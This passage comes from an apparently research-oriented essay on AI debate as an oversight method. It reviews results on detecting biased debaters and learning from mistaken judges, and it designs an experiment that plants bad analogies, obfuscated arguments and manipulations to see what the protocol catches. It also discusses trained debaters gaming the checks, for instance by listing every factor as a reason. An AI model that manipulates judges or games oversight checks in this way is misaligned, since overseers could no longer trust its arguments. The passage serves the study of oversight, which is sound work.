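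As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a consistent bias across many reports. Checking 100 reports together reveals a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single report. They prove that a debater with a large enough consistent bias wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased one still wins at least 60% of the time. But the judge must do more checking, and the guarantee covers only this way of sending a message.

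The rules for citing cases might reduce slant a little, because debaters must connect their evidence to a factor. But to prove that nobody can restore the files in the deletion case, a debater could still quote only emails that make the colleague look careless. Even if the verdict is right, the judge might treat the colleague unfairly afterwards. Averaging won't help, because nobody can measure an email's slant as a number.

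### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the debaters have to learn this from a series of verdicts. They find that a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. For some problems that the best learner could master with *d* mistakes if every verdict were right, *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer after each guess, the number grows roughly in proportion to *k* alone.

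A wrong ruling could do even more harm in a protocol with a case base, because it may force decisions in later cases as well as mislead the debaters in training. Someone should therefore review rulings before they become precedents.

Lechner and colleagues also describe problems where opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. This gives some support to letting debaters agree on a list of factors before they argue, though the result assumes that both cooperating debaters want to find the truth.

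### An experiment

The protocol needs questions whose answers researchers can check but judges don't already know. Some could be factual, such as whether a script will lose records, with past runs of the script as precedents. Researchers could check the answer by running the script on a test system. Others could concern authority, as in the deletion case. The people who wrote the agent's instructions would answer these questions in advance, and the judges would have to predict their answers.

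Five conditions would show which parts of the protocol help.

| Condition | What the judge gets | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | The facts and the past cases | Shows how well judges do without advice |
| Consultancy | One adviser who argues for an assigned answer | Shows what an opponent adds |
| Ordinary debate | Two debaters who can cite cases however they like | Shows what rules for analogies add |
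| Format only | Debaters who list factors and reasons | Shows whether writing these down is enough |
| Full protocol | The same format, with the program, the log and cross-examination | Shows what the checks add |

A sixth group could read a discussion between cooperating advisers, using the method that Jiang and colleagues tested. Each person should judge only one debate, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, so that one debate doesn't affect the next. Carro and colleagues also recorded what the judges believed beforehand without telling the debaters, and had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

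The researchers would then plant bad analogies in the debates. Each kind should trouble a different part of the protocol.

| Planted fault | What should catch it | When it would get through |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked distinction | The program | The difference is not on the list of factors |
| Omitted counterexample | The program | The case is not in the case base |
| Unsupported factor | The opponent, using the quoted evidence | The evidence is unclear or missing |
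| Irrelevant similarity | The fixed list of factors | The list itself contains an irrelevant factor |
| Convenient description | The written definitions | A definition is too broad |
| Redefined word | Cross-examination | The earlier copies give the same vague answer |
| Obfuscated argument | Nothing in these rules | Usually |

Some planted distinctions should involve facts that are missing from the list of factors. Otherwise the experiment would test the program only on the problems it was built to solve. Some debates should also contain good analogies and honest corrections, to show whether the rules make judges too suspicious.

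The experiment by Liu and colleagues is a useful model for planting these faults. They wrote 68 debates about detective stories and added manipulative arguments sometimes to the correct side and sometimes to the wrong one, which let them separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of being right. They asked people about manipulation only after the verdict, so the questions wouldn't put anyone on guard.

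But when they added a manipulation, they rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches. The opponent therefore never answered the manipulation, although debate is mainly supposed to make such answers possible. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six model judges and had pushed none the other way, so these were probably more effective than typical ones. A test of analogies should let the opponent respond and include bad analogies that swayed no model judge.

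It would also need more people. The four kinds of manipulation that Liu and colleagues tested each moved verdicts by an estimated 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, but none of these effects was individually statistically significant. Researchers would need roughly 350 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Comparing seven kinds of planted fault would take considerably more people. Model judges could help choose which faults to test on people.

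The main measure would be how often judges reach the right answer. The researchers should also record:

- how far each planted fault moves verdicts towards the side that uses it
- whether the judge can say what was wrong with the analogy
- how often judges reject sound analogies or punish honest corrections
- how much time the judge spends, and how much the honest debater has to write

If the format alone did as well as the full protocol, the program and the log wouldn't be worth using. The protocol would also fail if it caught more bad analogies but made judges reject just as many good ones. And if the protocol helped only with distinctions on the list of factors, the organisation would do better to improve the list.

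A second stage should train the debaters to win, because untrained models may not try to game the rules. Kenton and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy during training with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. Researchers could train one group of debaters under ordinary rules and another under the full protocol, and see which judge's score falls first. They should also count how often debaters list every available factor as their reason, because that tactic would make the check on reasons useless long before it lowered the judge's score.
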